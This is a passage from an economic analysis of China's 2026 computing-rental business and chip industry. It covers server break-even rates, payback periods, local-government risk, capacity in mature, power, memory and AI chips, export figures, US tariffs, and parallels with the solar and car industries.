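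Operators therefore want long contracts. Some sign customers to five-year "closed" contracts that fix the number of machines and the monthly fee, and a customer who leaves early still owes the rest (Yin, *算力租赁“账本”*, Securities Times, 2026). Litong Electronics, a listed company with a steady supply of high-end Nvidia chips and three-year contracts with large customers, made a net profit of 634 million yuan on computing revenue of 1.27 billion in the first half of 2026 (TMTPost, *一张显卡两周跌4000块，算力租赁的“房东”们被套住了*, 2026). The same article describes a small centre in Ningxia that loses money even when fully rented, taking in about 100,000 yuan a month and spending 110,000.

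Resale values can change the result in either direction. If the owner can sell the server at the end, the resale price should be subtracted from the purchase price before the cost is spread over the service life. Selling the 7-million-yuan B300 for a fifth of its price after five years would lower its break-even rate from 69 to 57 per cent.

In 2026 some servers gained value as they aged. TrendForce describes an H200 system bought for 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 that was worth 3 million after more than a year of use. Even if nobody had rented it for those 14 months, the owner could have sold it at that valuation for 550,000 yuan more than it cost, against running costs of 210,000 at the assumed rate. Rising hardware prices can make a centre without customers look profitable. But the owner has to sell to realise the gain, and many owners selling at once would push the price down.

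Buyers who paid the 2026 price face the opposite risk, that prices will fall. If the price of a B300 server fell back from 7 million to 4 million yuan within a year, the server would lose 250,000 yuan of value a month, more than the highest monthly rent. Prices of less powerful cards have already dropped. TMTPost reports that one version of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that small operators rent out for AI work, fell from as much as 27,000 yuan in June 2026 to 14,000 by early December.

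Five years may be too short a life to assume for the best chips. Until late 2025, financial analysts criticised computing companies for writing off their chips over six years, because the analysts expected rents to keep falling, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Rents then rose. A six-year life would lower the break-even rate of the 7-million-yuan server to 59 per cent. But spot rents for Nvidia's B200 rose 28 per cent between May and November 2026, while rents on two-year contracts rose only 14 per cent, according to Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* (2026). One likely reason for the gap is that customers expect the shortage to ease within two years.

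### Why Chinese chips can cost more to run

In July 2026 an operator in the Yangtze delta was asking 13,500 yuan a month for a server with eight of Huawei's Ascend 910B2 chips. This was a tenth of the H200 rent, but such servers were still hard to let. SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026) attributes this more to a lack of suitable work than to the price. Some interested companies wanted to connect the machines to clusters in their own data centres, but the operator could not easily move them. Supply of Huawei's newer 910C was tight at the same time, so the demand for Ascend chips described earlier doesn't extend to every model.

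The break-even rule also gives the most an operator could pay for this server. This calculation assumes that the server costs 7,500 yuan a month to run, half as much as the Nvidia ones. Full rental at July's rent then leaves 6,000 yuan a month, or 360,000 yuan over five years. That is 45,000 yuan per chip, with nothing left for the rest of the machine. An operator who paid more than 360,000 yuan for the server can't recover the money in five years at that rent, even if the server is always rented.

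Less efficient chips also raise the running cost of each job. If a domestic chip does half as much computing per unit of electricity, the same job uses twice as much. It may need more machines too, with more racks, network links and repairs. Operators must also employ engineers to help customers move their software from Nvidia's system. They can charge for that help only if the total price to the customer is still lower than the alternatives.

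Some centres with Chinese chips receive electricity discounts of up to 50 per cent. The full discount would offset a doubling of power use, but not the cost of the extra machines and engineers.

Cheap power also matters more to a centre that charges low rents. Halving the power bill of the B300 server in the example saves about 3,300 yuan a month, less than 2 per cent of its rent. If the Ascend server draws 5 kilowatts, the saving is about 1,100 yuan, but that is 8 per cent of its rent. A western city with low electricity prices therefore gives operators of older chips an advantage, although cheap power can't make up for a lack of customers.

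Nvidia told Reuters that it provides no service or support for grey-market Nvidia servers, so the owner must pay someone else to fix faults or accept a shorter working life for the servers.

### Ten-year paybacks and five-year machines

The Economic Observer has reported a payback period of 10.5 years for a computing project in Jinan, the capital of Shandong, or 8.3 years including wider benefits. A project in a district of Hubei needs more than ten years to pay back its investment, even though it gets 70 per cent of its orders from other provinces. The dealer cited by Huxiu says popular servers normally pay for themselves in 2.5 to 3 years, and rising hardware prices cut that to about two years for machines that investors bought cheaply in 2024 and 2025.

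A project that recovers its investment evenly over 10.5 years has recovered 48 per cent after five years. If the machines are worn out or obsolete by then, the owner must either buy new ones, which lengthens the payback period, or close with about half the investment lost. Counting the wider benefits raises the share recovered after five years to 60 per cent.

A computing centre's building can stand for decades, and its transformers and cables can serve several generations of servers. With a payback of 10.5 years, the Jinan project earns 9.5 per cent of its investment each year. Assuming the building and electrical equipment last 20 years and the machines five, that covers depreciation only if the machines make up no more than about 30 per cent of the investment. Including the wider benefits raises the limit to about 47 per cent.

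In an AI centre, where one server can cost millions of yuan, the machines are likely to make up much more than that. A ten-year payback could be reasonable for a project that is mostly building and power supply, with customers who bring their own servers, or for one whose planners included replacement machines in their estimate.

Even the long-lived parts may not stay useful for 20 years. Li and Wang report that the power a single rack needs has risen from 5–10 kilowatts to 30–100 or more. A hall built a few years ago may have sound walls and a working substation but too little power and cooling per rack for new machines. The owner would then have to rebuild it or settle for less demanding customers.

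The Hubei project shows that out-of-province orders don't guarantee a good return. It has at least partly overcome weak local demand, but its payback period is still about twice the likely lifespan of its machines. Its prices may be too low, or its machines too expensive for the work they do.

### Who bears the loss

Local governments fund many projects with special bonds, which each project is supposed to repay from its own income. If that income falls short, the government still owes the bondholders and has to find the money elsewhere, at a time when it earns less from land sales. If a ten-year bond is repaid in equal instalments, half the debt remains when machines that last five years need replacing, and the city may have to borrow again to buy new ones.

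Some contractors pay for construction upfront and collect the money later from the city or the project, which lets a city start building without cash. If the centre then earns too little, the contractor waits for payment, and its suppliers and lenders may wait too. The city's debt looks smaller than it is until the bill is paid.

Local state firms often take on projects that private investors turn down. A manager at one firm told *Outlook* that private computing companies had refused to take on his company's centre, and that the centre couldn't cover the depreciation on its machines. It earned just enough to pay its running costs. If its servers cost 2.45 million yuan each and last five years, the firm loses 490,000 yuan a year in depreciation on each one.

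Once a firm owns the machines, it is better off renting them out at any price above their running cost than leaving them idle, just as the chip plant in the earlier example is better off keeping its lines running. Such low rents make it harder for other operators to cover their full costs.

Accounting can delay when such a loss appears. Most private companies write off their servers over five years, but some state firms take ten, Yin reports. With a ten-year write-off, the 7-million-yuan B300 server appears to break even at 39 per cent rental instead of 69 per cent. A state firm can therefore undercut a private competitor and still report a profit. But if the server is worthless after five years, the firm must write off the remaining half of its price at once.

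Private companies have also taken large risks. At eight listed companies with computing businesses, yearly depreciation rose from 1.6 billion yuan in 2023 to 5.0 billion in 2025, though some of that came from their older businesses. In May 2026, Shengshi Technology planned to buy 7.1 billion yuan of equipment, but it had 1.3 billion in cash at the end of March. According to Yin's *算力租赁“众生相”* (2026), companies from tourism, dyes and garden design have moved into computing, and some newcomers have failed to deliver or abandoned their projects.

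Maixinlin, an aerospace-parts maker in Jiangsu, ordered 128 servers for 890 million yuan in June 2026 and paid a deposit of 267 million. The servers never arrived, and on 1 December the company announced that it had cancelled the order. It is trying to recover the deposit. TMTPost argues that a fall of almost 40 per cent in rents on multi-year Nvidia contracts had already ruined the deal. But Silicon Data's figures show long-contract rents for the B200 rising, which is hard to reconcile with that argument, and the failed delivery is enough to explain the cancellation. If Maixinlin cannot recover the deposit, it will have lost more than it would have by running an unprofitable centre.

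Banks take on risk when they lend against servers. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) cites financing documents, obtained by Bloomberg, that describe a 200-million-yuan loan from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank to Lingmeixin, which its website describes as a drone distributor. Lingmeixin used the money to buy 32 B300 servers in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China. The bank's security was the servers and a 432-million-yuan rental contract with the AI company Moonshot. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with Lingmeixin.

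If the contract is sound, it will bring in rent worth more than twice the loan. Otherwise, the bank depends on the servers' resale value. At April's price of 7 million yuan each, they were worth 224 million, slightly more than the loan. At the late-2025 price, they would sell for 128 million, leaving 72 million uncovered if Lingmeixin had repaid nothing. Another buyer could also be hard to find, because the chips need an American licence to enter China.

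Huxiu reports that some operators borrow against their servers to buy more, then borrow against those. Lenders look at the servers' resale value, rental rates and the stability of contracts, which tend to worsen together in a slump. A fall in rents would reduce both the operators' income and the value of the lenders' collateral.

### Can taxes and new companies make up for a loss?

City officials can reply that a computing centre is public infrastructure. Roads and libraries rarely pay for themselves either, and a centre that loses money might still benefit the city if it attracts companies that pay taxes and employ people.

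A centre with 100 servers costing 2.45 million yuan each would lose 49 million yuan a year if, like the one in *Outlook*, it covered its running costs but not depreciation. VAT on most information services is 6 per cent, so the local half brings a city about 3 yuan for every 100 yuan of value that a software company adds. To recover this loss from VAT alone, the city would need companies that add more than 1.6 billion yuan of value a year and would not have been there without the centre. Other taxes would reduce that figure, but young AI companies often make no profit and so pay little or no income tax.

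Jinan's two payback periods show roughly how much planners expect from these wider benefits. To shorten the payback from 10.5 to 8.3 years, the benefits would have to add about 27 per cent to the project's own yearly earnings. To shorten it to five years, they would have to be slightly larger than those earnings, or about four times what the estimate implies.

The benefits also don't automatically go to whoever bears the loss. Taxes from a new company go to the government budget, while the local state firm still owes its bank for the servers. If the city wants the centre for its wider benefits, it can pay the firm openly each year, so residents can compare the cost with the results. Leaving the loss in the firm's accounts makes that comparison much harder.

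Customers outside the city weaken the case further. The Hubei project's district can collect VAT on computing the project sells to other provinces, but the buyers employ people and pay most of their taxes elsewhere. A centre that sells mainly to distant customers therefore has to be justified by its own income.

The case for a local centre is strongest when users need machines nearby because of network delay or data rules. A city that wants to help other companies could offer vouchers valid at any centre, and stop offering them if the benefits don't appear. If the city builds its own centre, it also takes the loss as the machines fall in value, and must pay to replace them about every five years.

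## Which chip markets have too much capacity and which have too little

China's chip plants were busier and more profitable in late 2026 than the warnings of two years earlier suggested. The clearest surplus is in silicon carbide, a material for power chips, though the best price evidence for that surplus dates from early 2025. Memory and AI processors are scarce. Demand for ordinary chips has caught up with the capacity of China's plants for now, but China is building most of the new capacity.

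| Market | What the chips do | Some Chinese makers and where they are | Supply in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature-node logic | Control cars, appliances, screens and factory equipment | SMIC (Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen), Nexchip (Hefei), XLMEC (Chongqing) | Tight at large foundries |
| Power chips | Switch and convert electricity | SMIC, Guangzhou Summit (silicon carbide wafers) | Silicon tight, silicon carbide probably in surplus |
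| Memory | Store data | ChangXin (Hefei), YMTC (Wuhan) | Scarce |
| AI processors | Train and run AI models | Huawei, with SMIC as manufacturer | Scarce |

A plant can't quickly switch between these products, so a shortage in one market does little to reduce a surplus in another.

### Mature-node logic

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process, or node, by a length in nanometres. Mature nodes are usually those of 28 nanometres and above. Chips made on these nodes accounted for 88 per cent of world chip sales by number in 2023 but only 40 per cent by value, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026). Most Chinese capacity belongs to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and the largest of them is SMIC.

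Many cities want their own foundry. Nikkei Asia's *Global tech industry braces for “China shock” in mature chips*, from early 2025, lists Chongqing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Guangzhou, Qingdao and Ningbo among the local governments backing new chipmakers. Companies from other industries also took stakes, including the air-conditioner maker Gree and the food-delivery company Meituan.

The usual first argument for a glut is that China's capacity for these chips grew more than four times as fast as world demand between 2015 and 2023 (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *Made in China 2025*, 2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, puts annual growth at 12.1 per cent for capacity and 2.9 per cent for demand. At those rates, China's capacity grew to 2.5 times its 2015 level, while world demand rose by about a quarter.

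But this compares China's capacity with world demand, and a country that starts small can outgrow the world market for years just by replacing imports. Comparing world capacity with world demand is fairer. DIGITIMES reports that China's mature-node capacity rose from 1.2 million to 3.0 million wafers a month. The association puts China's share of the world total at 19 per cent in 2015 and 33 per cent in 2023, which implies that world capacity rose from about 6.3 million to 9.1 million, or between 4 and 5 per cent a year. If the association counted demand in similar units, world capacity grew roughly one and a half times as fast as demand, rather than four times.

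By 2024 there were signs of a glut. Average chip prices in China fell by more than 10 per cent that year, and mature-node plants worldwide ran well below 80 per cent of capacity, according to Hutcheson's *The Chip Insider®– China’s IC Market Flooding*. Some chipmakers went bankrupt. Hutcheson contrasts the price fall with a rise of over 50 per cent outside China, but this is weak evidence of dumping because much of the difference probably comes from expensive AI processors, which sell mostly outside China.

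The market has since tightened. Foundries work on wafers 8 or 12 inches across, and the older 8-inch lines still make many of the chips that manage power in electronic devices. TrendForce research, reported by the trade publication I-Connect007, puts average 8-inch utilisation at the world's ten largest foundries at nearly 90 per cent in 2026, up from about 80 per cent in 2025. Foundries have also raised their prices.

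Part of that rise came from capacity cuts, because TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea have been reducing their 8-inch lines since the second half of 2025. If the ten firms' total capacity fell by 5 per cent, for example, unchanged output would lift utilisation from 80 to 84 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent would then take about 7 per cent more output.

SMIC used 97.3 per cent of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, up from 95.8 per cent a year earlier (文, *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*, 2026). A plant with too much capacity can still have high utilisation if it sells below full cost, but SMIC made an operating profit of $710 million on revenue of $3.19 billion (凤凰网, *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%*, 2026). It is less clear whether this profit is a normal return on SMIC's investment, which Nikkei Asia put at over $7 billion a year in the two years to early 2025.

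SMIC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 22.0 per cent to 29.9 per cent in a year. Its plants were almost as full a year earlier, so most of the improvement probably came from prices and product mix. Revenue per wafer rose by about 11 per cent to around $1,008, though 凤凰网 notes that changes in product mix affect this figure.

That margin could shrink quickly, because depreciation would stay about the same if orders fell. It came to $946 million, or 42 per cent of SMIC's production costs. If utilisation dropped to 80 per cent while prices held and all other production costs fell in proportion, the gross margin would be about 23 per cent. A 10 per cent price cut on top of that would reduce it to 15 per cent. SMIC expected a gross margin of 26 to 28 per cent for the fourth quarter.

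SMIC is also a poor guide to the newcomers. *China's Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity*, a 2024 CSIS commentary by Andreas Schumacher, cites an industry executive who sorted Chinese plants into those that could compete worldwide, those that were small and inefficient, and those that were unproductive or even mothballed. An average for the ten largest foundries would not include the mothballed plants, so small local plants could be idle while SMIC is full.

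### What happens when the new plants open

Chinese foundries account for nearly 70 per cent of the world's current expansion in 12-inch mature capacity, according to I-Connect007. One of them is Nexchip, which Hefei's city government helped to finance. It mainly makes display-driver and camera-sensor chips, and its supply was already tight. Xinhua reported in August that Nexchip's 35.5 billion yuan fourth phase would start production in the last quarter of 2026.

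Much of the new demand for Chinese foundries comes from competitors leaving parts of the market. TSMC plans to reduce its 12-inch mature capacity over the next one to three years. Other Taiwanese foundries are moving lines from display and camera chips to power chips, which earn more. Since the second half of 2025, their customers have been shifting orders to China, where prices are steadier and capacity is available. TrendForce expects TSMC's cuts to have their full effect only after the second half of 2027, because a new design takes nearly a year to reach mass production.

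Once Chinese chipmakers have taken over their competitors' orders, any new plants will need growth in total demand or a further retreat by foreign chipmakers. TrendForce projected that China would have 39 per cent of the world's mature chip capacity by 2027, up from around 31 per cent of production in 2023, according to Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice*. DIGITIMES puts China's share of world chip purchases at 29 per cent. That figure covers all chips, not just mature ones, but it suggests China would have to export some of its output, either as chips or inside other products.

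### How the arguments of 2024 have held up

In 2024, Triolo, writing for CSIS, and Ebrahimi, in a memo for the French think tank IFRI, argued that fears of a mature-chip glut were exaggerated. Both expected China's new plants to replace imports instead of flooding foreign markets. SMIC's sales support this view so far. Customers in China provided about 80 per cent of its revenue in 2023, and Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that the share was 90.8 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

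Triolo also cited an unpublished industry study, which estimated that if China completed every plant it had announced, Chinese plants could supply around 90 per cent of domestic demand for mature chips by 2030, compared with 37 per cent in 2020. Some of that capacity would lack domestic customers unless almost every buyer in China, including foreign companies with factories there, switched to Chinese suppliers. For example, if domestic demand is 100 units and Chinese plants can make 90 but win orders for only 70, more than a fifth of their capacity has no domestic customer.

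Bernstein Research was more worried than Triolo, but its timetable was similar. Schumacher quotes its May 2024 estimate that China would need about four more years to meet its own needs in mature logic chips if it kept spending at the 2023 rate. The optimists and pessimists therefore both expected China to come close to supplying itself between 2028 and 2030. They disagree about whether construction will slow before then. The strong results of 2026 can't settle that question, and they may encourage more building.

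Triolo's claim that foundries guard against overcapacity because they make chips to order is only partly convincing. Working to order keeps unsold chips from piling up, but a foundry still has to build its plant before it knows what the orders will be. Schumacher's commentary gives better evidence of restraint, reporting that SMIC's chief executive responded to the oversupply of 2024 by promising to expand more cautiously.

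Ebrahimi's argument about investment has held up worst. Ebrahimi put the total 2023 capital spending of 17 major Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC, at $1.7 billion, and inferred that they might struggle to expand as fast as demand. But Nikkei Asia reported that SMIC alone was spending more than four times as much. China also imported a record amount of chipmaking equipment in 2025, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026). Demand has kept up with the large foundries even though they invested heavily.

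### Power chips and Chongqing

Ordinary silicon power chips are selling well, partly because AI servers need many of them. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said AI-related demand had grown faster than the company expected, including for BCD chips, which combine power control with other circuits. Industrial and car customers provided 19.3 per cent of SMIC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 11.9 per cent a year earlier. Total revenue also grew by a third, so sales to those customers more than doubled.

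Silicon carbide chips handle higher voltages and temperatures than silicon ones, which makes them useful in electric cars. An executive at a Taiwanese equipment maker described "a bloody price war" in silicon carbide wafers. A sales director told Nikkei Asia that a standard six-inch wafer from the American company Wolfspeed had cost $1,500 two years earlier, while some Chinese suppliers were now asking $500 or less.

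Sellers were losing money as the price fell by two-thirds, which suggests that greater efficiency alone did not cause the fall. The Japanese producer Rohm had reported consecutive quarterly losses since mid-2024, and Wolfspeed's shares had fallen by more than 96 per cent from their 2021 peak. Doris Hsu, who chairs the wafer maker GlobalWafers, blamed slower demand for electric vehicles and too many Chinese companies expanding at once, and said that nobody could make a proper profit.

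Some Chinese companies bought machines for eight-inch silicon carbide wafers before they could make such wafers well. They cut each wafer down to six inches and kept the centre, which has fewer defects. This discarded about 44 per cent of the wafer's area. Existing orders do not easily explain these purchases, though the companies may have bought the machines to learn the process. Later demand may have used up some of the surplus, since data centres also need silicon carbide chips.

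Chongqing has projects in both kinds of power chip. XLMEC, one of the newcomers in Nikkei Asia's list, is among a group working on mature chips for cars and connected devices. In 2023 STMicroelectronics, a European chipmaker, and Sanan, a Chinese one, announced a joint silicon carbide plant in the city. It would make chips only for STMicroelectronics, which would sell them to its customers in China. Sanan planned a separate plant to supply the wafers.

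Low silicon carbide wafer prices help the joint venture, which buys wafers, at least until competitors with the same savings cut what they charge carmakers. The same low prices hurt Sanan's wafer plant, which has to sell in an oversupplied market. Overcapacity can therefore help one plant and hurt another in a city that supports a complete local supply chain.

Chongqing has a better argument for power chips than for much of its computing capacity, because it already has carmakers. Ebrahimi reported in 2024 that China bought about 90 per cent of its car chips from abroad, which left many imports to replace. But Triolo found that chips from Chinese foundries were still significantly less reliable for cars than those from foreign suppliers such as Infineon and NXP. The city's planned test platform for automotive-grade chips addresses that obstacle directly.

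But carmakers take a long time to approve a new chip, and the plant's equipment loses value while they test the chip. Larger competitors are also ahead. SMIC had begun making automotive-grade chips in volume by early 2025, and the carmaker BYD builds its own chip plants. A Chongqing plant with long-term orders from local carmakers could do well even in a crowded market. A plant that has only an agreement with the city and an expectation that local carmakers will buy is much closer to the supply-driven expansion that analysts warn about.

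### Memory and the export boom

AI data centres have made memory scarce worldwide, which has helped China's two main memory producers. ChangXin makes the working memory that processors use, and YMTC makes flash memory. Xinhua reports that ChangXin listed its shares at the end of July 2026 and became the most valuable company on China's mainland stock market. The listing makes it easier for ChangXin to pay for new plants, but it doesn't show how full its existing ones are.

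The shortage has also raised the value of China's chip exports, which reached $216 billion in the first seven months of 2026, up 99.5 per cent from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). That is more than the $201.9 billion Chi reported for all of 2025.

Hardly any of the recent growth in the value of China's chip exports came from selling more chips. In September export value rose by 136 per cent to $44.95 billion, but the number of chips rose by only 1 per cent to 32.7 billion, according to 观察者网's *AI热潮推高价格，中国9月集成电路出口激增136%* (2026). The average exported chip therefore sold for about $1.37, up from 59 cents a year earlier. In October export value rose by 137.1 per cent, and 张's *同比大涨35.2%！10月出口继续高位运行* (2026) cites an estimate that prices rose by 143 per cent. If so, China exported about 2 per cent fewer chips than a year earlier.

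A worldwide memory shortage explains the higher average price in these figures more simply than a shift towards advanced chips does, though such a shift may account for some of it. The figures contradict a popular explanation given by Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology commentator quoted in *China’s semiconductor exports surge 103.9% in Jan-Aug* (Ma, 2026), who credits the export boom more to the development of China's own chip industry than to the AI boom. If better plants were the main cause, one would expect either many more chips or a big shift towards advanced ones.

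A doubling of export revenue also doesn't rule out a glut in ordinary chips. If a country exports 90 simple chips at 20 cents each and 10 memory chips at $4, the average price is 58 cents. If the price of memory then triples to $12 while the simple chips fall to 15 cents, the average rises to about $1.34. Export revenue grows by 130 per cent even though nine chips in ten have become a quarter cheaper. SMIC's higher revenue per wafer, however, suggests that ordinary chips haven't become cheaper.

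The customs figures also include chips from foreign-owned plants in China. Chip imports are rising quickly too, but they aren't good evidence of Chinese demand. Gao Shiwang, a spokesman for the chamber of commerce that covers machinery and electronics, told 张 that import growth essentially mirrors the export boom.

Good figures for 2026 could be more misleading about 2030 in memory than in any other chip market. High prices encourage memory producers everywhere to expand at the same time, but the new plants open only later. Wen Bin, chief economist at China Minsheng Bank, said higher prices were already limiting how many AI products customers bought. The leading memory makers in Hefei and Wuhan are profitable for now, but they will come under more pressure when memory prices fall.

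### Why AI processors are still scarce

Huawei shipped around 812,000 AI chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. Huawei depends on SMIC's most advanced stable process, roughly equivalent to 7 nanometres. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 93 per cent of that process's capacity is in use, but the figure may describe the whole company rather than its advanced lines, since SMIC's company-wide rate was 93.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. Either way, other Chinese AI chip designers compete with Huawei for the same wafers.

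A city can't end this shortage by offering land and subsidies, because an advanced plant needs machines that China can't freely buy or yet make well. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Chi that the main weaknesses are in design software, high-end materials and lithography machines, which print the circuits on the wafer. Local support can pay for a plant's building, and for most of the equipment if the plant makes mature-node or silicon carbide chips, because American export controls largely don't cover that equipment.

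A plant with the right machines may still produce few working chips. The share of chips that work is called the yield. A wafer with room for 60 processors gives 18 working ones at a yield of 30 per cent and 36 at 60 per cent. Doubling the yield therefore adds as much output as a second plant would, but it takes skilled engineers and a lot of practice.

Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. The scarcest part sets the limit on finished products:

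finished processors = the smaller of (wafers × processors per wafer × yield) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per processor)

For example, 1,000 wafers with 60 processors each and a yield of 40 per cent give 24,000 good processors. If there is only enough memory for 15,000, the other 9,000 cannot be used until more memory arrives, and another processor plant would only add to the surplus. Tom's Hardware reports that China's supply of this memory is very limited, which restricts how many AI chips Huawei can assemble.

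Export controls therefore help explain why China can have a shortage of AI processors and a surplus of ordinary chips or silicon carbide. Investors and local governments put their chip money into products they can buy the equipment to make. The two markets still overlap somewhat. The Congressional Research Service cites experts who believe that up to 80 per cent of the technology carries over from one node to the next. A mature-node plant that trains good engineers may therefore be of some use for advanced chips later, but this is a weak reason to build more such plants when there is already a surplus.

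Demand for Chinese AI processors also depends partly on government rules. In August 2025 Beijing began requiring data centres to buy at least half of their chips from domestic suppliers, and in November it barred foreign AI chips from state-funded projects. It reportedly told projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove any foreign AI chips already installed. The planned national computing network would get at least 80 per cent of its technology from Chinese suppliers, but one estimate suggests they will meet only about 76 per cent of China's demand for AI chips by 2030.

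The orders behind this shortage come from builders of computing centres, including the kind of local projects that struggle to find customers. Chipmakers could have full order books because cities are building too many centres. If those cities stopped building, some of the demand for processors, and for the memory and power chips in the same servers, would disappear. Zhao Haijun of SMIC has warned about this risk, comparing the rush to build data centres to building highways before there is any traffic.

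### How a surplus reaches other countries

The most obvious route is direct exports at low prices. One industry executive told Schumacher that some Chinese mature chips cost up to 30 per cent less than Western ones. The lower prices could come from unfair subsidies, lawful public support or investors who accept smaller profits. Sarah Stewart, who heads the Washington think tank Silverado, treats price suppression as a threat in her testimony to the US-China commission (Stewart 2025, in *Dominance by Design*).

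Ebrahimi expected a less direct effect, in which Chinese customers switch to local suppliers and Western chipmakers have to sell more outside China, pushing down prices there. American tariffs on Chinese chips can't prevent this, because the extra chips in the American market come from American and European plants.

Chinese chips also arrive inside finished products, where they are hard to trace. When the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security surveyed American companies in 2024, 44 per cent couldn't tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries.

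The United States already has a 50 per cent tariff on chips imported from China, which followed a 2018 trade investigation. A second investigation examined China's chip policies, with a focus on mature nodes. The US Trade Representative's *Notice of Action* (2025) found those policies "actionable" and announced an additional tariff, set at zero until 23 June 2027. The Trade Representative must announce the new rate at least 30 days before that date. The additional tariff covers 18 categories of goods and comes on top of the existing 50 per cent, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Issues Affirmative Determination in China Semiconductor Section 301 Investigation* (2026). The new rate was still unannounced when the law firm Covington published *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* in August 2026.

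If the extra rate were 25 per cent, an importer would owe 75 cents in these two tariffs on a one-dollar Chinese chip, but would owe neither tariff on the same chip inside a washing machine. The Congressional Research Service therefore lists a tariff on Chinese chips embedded in other products among the options for Congress. Companies would first have to find out which chips they use, and the 2024 survey suggests that many would struggle to do so.

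Washington is also investigating excess manufacturing capacity more broadly, in China and other countries. It opened this investigation and another on forced labour after the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 against many of President Trump's earlier tariffs, as Dorsey's *New Section 301 Tariffs* explains. The forced-labour case has already led to a 12.5 per cent tariff on China.

In comments for the think tank CNAS on the excess-capacity case, Kilcrease and Gertz use mature chips as their example. They recommend tariffs on China together with binding agreements among America's partners to support demand for chips from other suppliers. These measures would give non-Chinese plants a reason to stay open even when Chinese chips are cheaper. They would also raise costs for chip buyers when foundries are already increasing their prices.

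## What earlier Chinese building races led to

The warning's third premise is that an excess lasts because building continues and weak projects don't close. This is half right about solar panels, where Chinese companies have cut back on new factories but most of the big loss-making producers are still open after three years. Carmakers have also been slow to close plants, although they have exported some of their surplus. Among chip projects, the Hongxin foundry in Wuhan closed without making a chip for sale, while ChangXin Memory in Hefei lost money for years and then became the most valuable company on China's mainland stock market.

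### Solar panels

Chinese solar companies expanded very quickly from 2020. By 2024 the world's factories could make 1,405 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels a year, and 83 per cent of that capacity was in China, according to pv magazine's *Thirty-five countries now operate GW-scale annual PV markets* (2025). The world installed nearly 698 GW in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026). China's 2024 capacity, about 1,170 GW a year, was 1.7 times that amount.

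CSIS's *China's Solar Industry Is in Upheaval* reports that solar module prices halved in 2023 and fell another 25 per cent in 2024. Polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, fell from 230,000 yuan a tonne to 65,000 in 2023 and by another 40 per cent in 2024, which would leave it at about 39,000 yuan, a total fall of 83 per cent.

The losses have lasted since the final quarter of 2023. In the first nine months of 2026, 19 of the 22 listed companies that make solar panels and their main components lost money, and the group's net loss was 31.4 billion yuan (魏, 2026, *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿*). Longi, one of the largest, has lost money for 12 quarters in a row. Xiao (2026) reported in the trade publication PV Tech that five big producers had forecast combined losses of 28.9 to 32.8 billion yuan for 2025.

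The wider solar industry is in better shape than its panel makers. Of 99 listed solar companies, 56 made a combined profit of 36.1 billion yuan, and the other 43 lost 37.1 billion. The most profitable was Sungrow, a Hefei company that makes inverters, which convert a panel's current for the grid. A city with a solar cluster could therefore have done well or badly depending on which part of the supply chain it had attracted.

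Polysilicon plants run furthest below capacity in the solar supply chain. They were expected to make 105,000 tonnes in October, using about 35 per cent of their capacity, according to *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元* (陆, 2026). That implies a full capacity of about 300,000 tonnes a month. For November, an industry association forecast output of 84,000 tonnes and demand of 90,000. Producers held 587,000 tonnes in stock at the end of October, and clearing it would take about eight years if it fell by that 6,000-tonne gap each month. Output varies with the seasons because plants in the south-west depend on hydropower, but the demand forecast for November equals only 30 per cent of capacity, far too little for a balanced market.

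A fall in demand explains some of this. China installed 110.8 GW of new solar power in the first nine months of 2026, 53.9 per cent less than a year earlier, though installations recovered in the third quarter. Most of the leading producers also reduced their losses in that quarter.

Securities Daily's *透视光伏行业三季报* (2026) credits newer, more efficient production lines for the improvement. Its main example is Aiko, which sells its panels abroad for 10 to 50 per cent more than standard ones and made a quarterly profit of 44.6 million yuan. But 魏's figures show that Aiko still lost 24.6 million yuan excluding one-off items, so even this company had not quite recovered.

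Investment responded to the glut much faster than existing plants did. The International Energy Agency's review *Recent trends* found that world investment in factories for six clean energy technologies fell from nearly $220 billion in 2023 to less than $200 billion in 2024. The agency estimates it fell again in 2025, mainly because companies in China invested less in solar and wind manufacturing. Three years of losses is still less than the five to seven years that Mayr and colleagues require, but a quick end looks unlikely given the polysilicon figures.

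### Electric vehicles

In mid-2025 the electric-vehicle industry was using less than half of its capacity, even though the number of makers had begun to fall in 2024, according to TopAuto's *Even China thinks it's making too many cars*. The official utilisation rate for all carmaking, which also covers petrol cars and parts makers, was much higher, at 70.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. That rate was about 83 per cent in 2017, according to Huxiu, and companies are still building new plants.

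Some of the spare capacity comes from the shift to electric cars. German carmakers' joint ventures used less than half of their Chinese capacity in 2025 as buyers turned to local brands (Huang, 2026, *German joint ventures in China fall below 50% utilization as imports weaken*). Electric and plug-in hybrid models now make up over 65 per cent of new car sales in China, so a city with a petrol-car plant can have overcapacity while a popular electric model made elsewhere has a waiting list.

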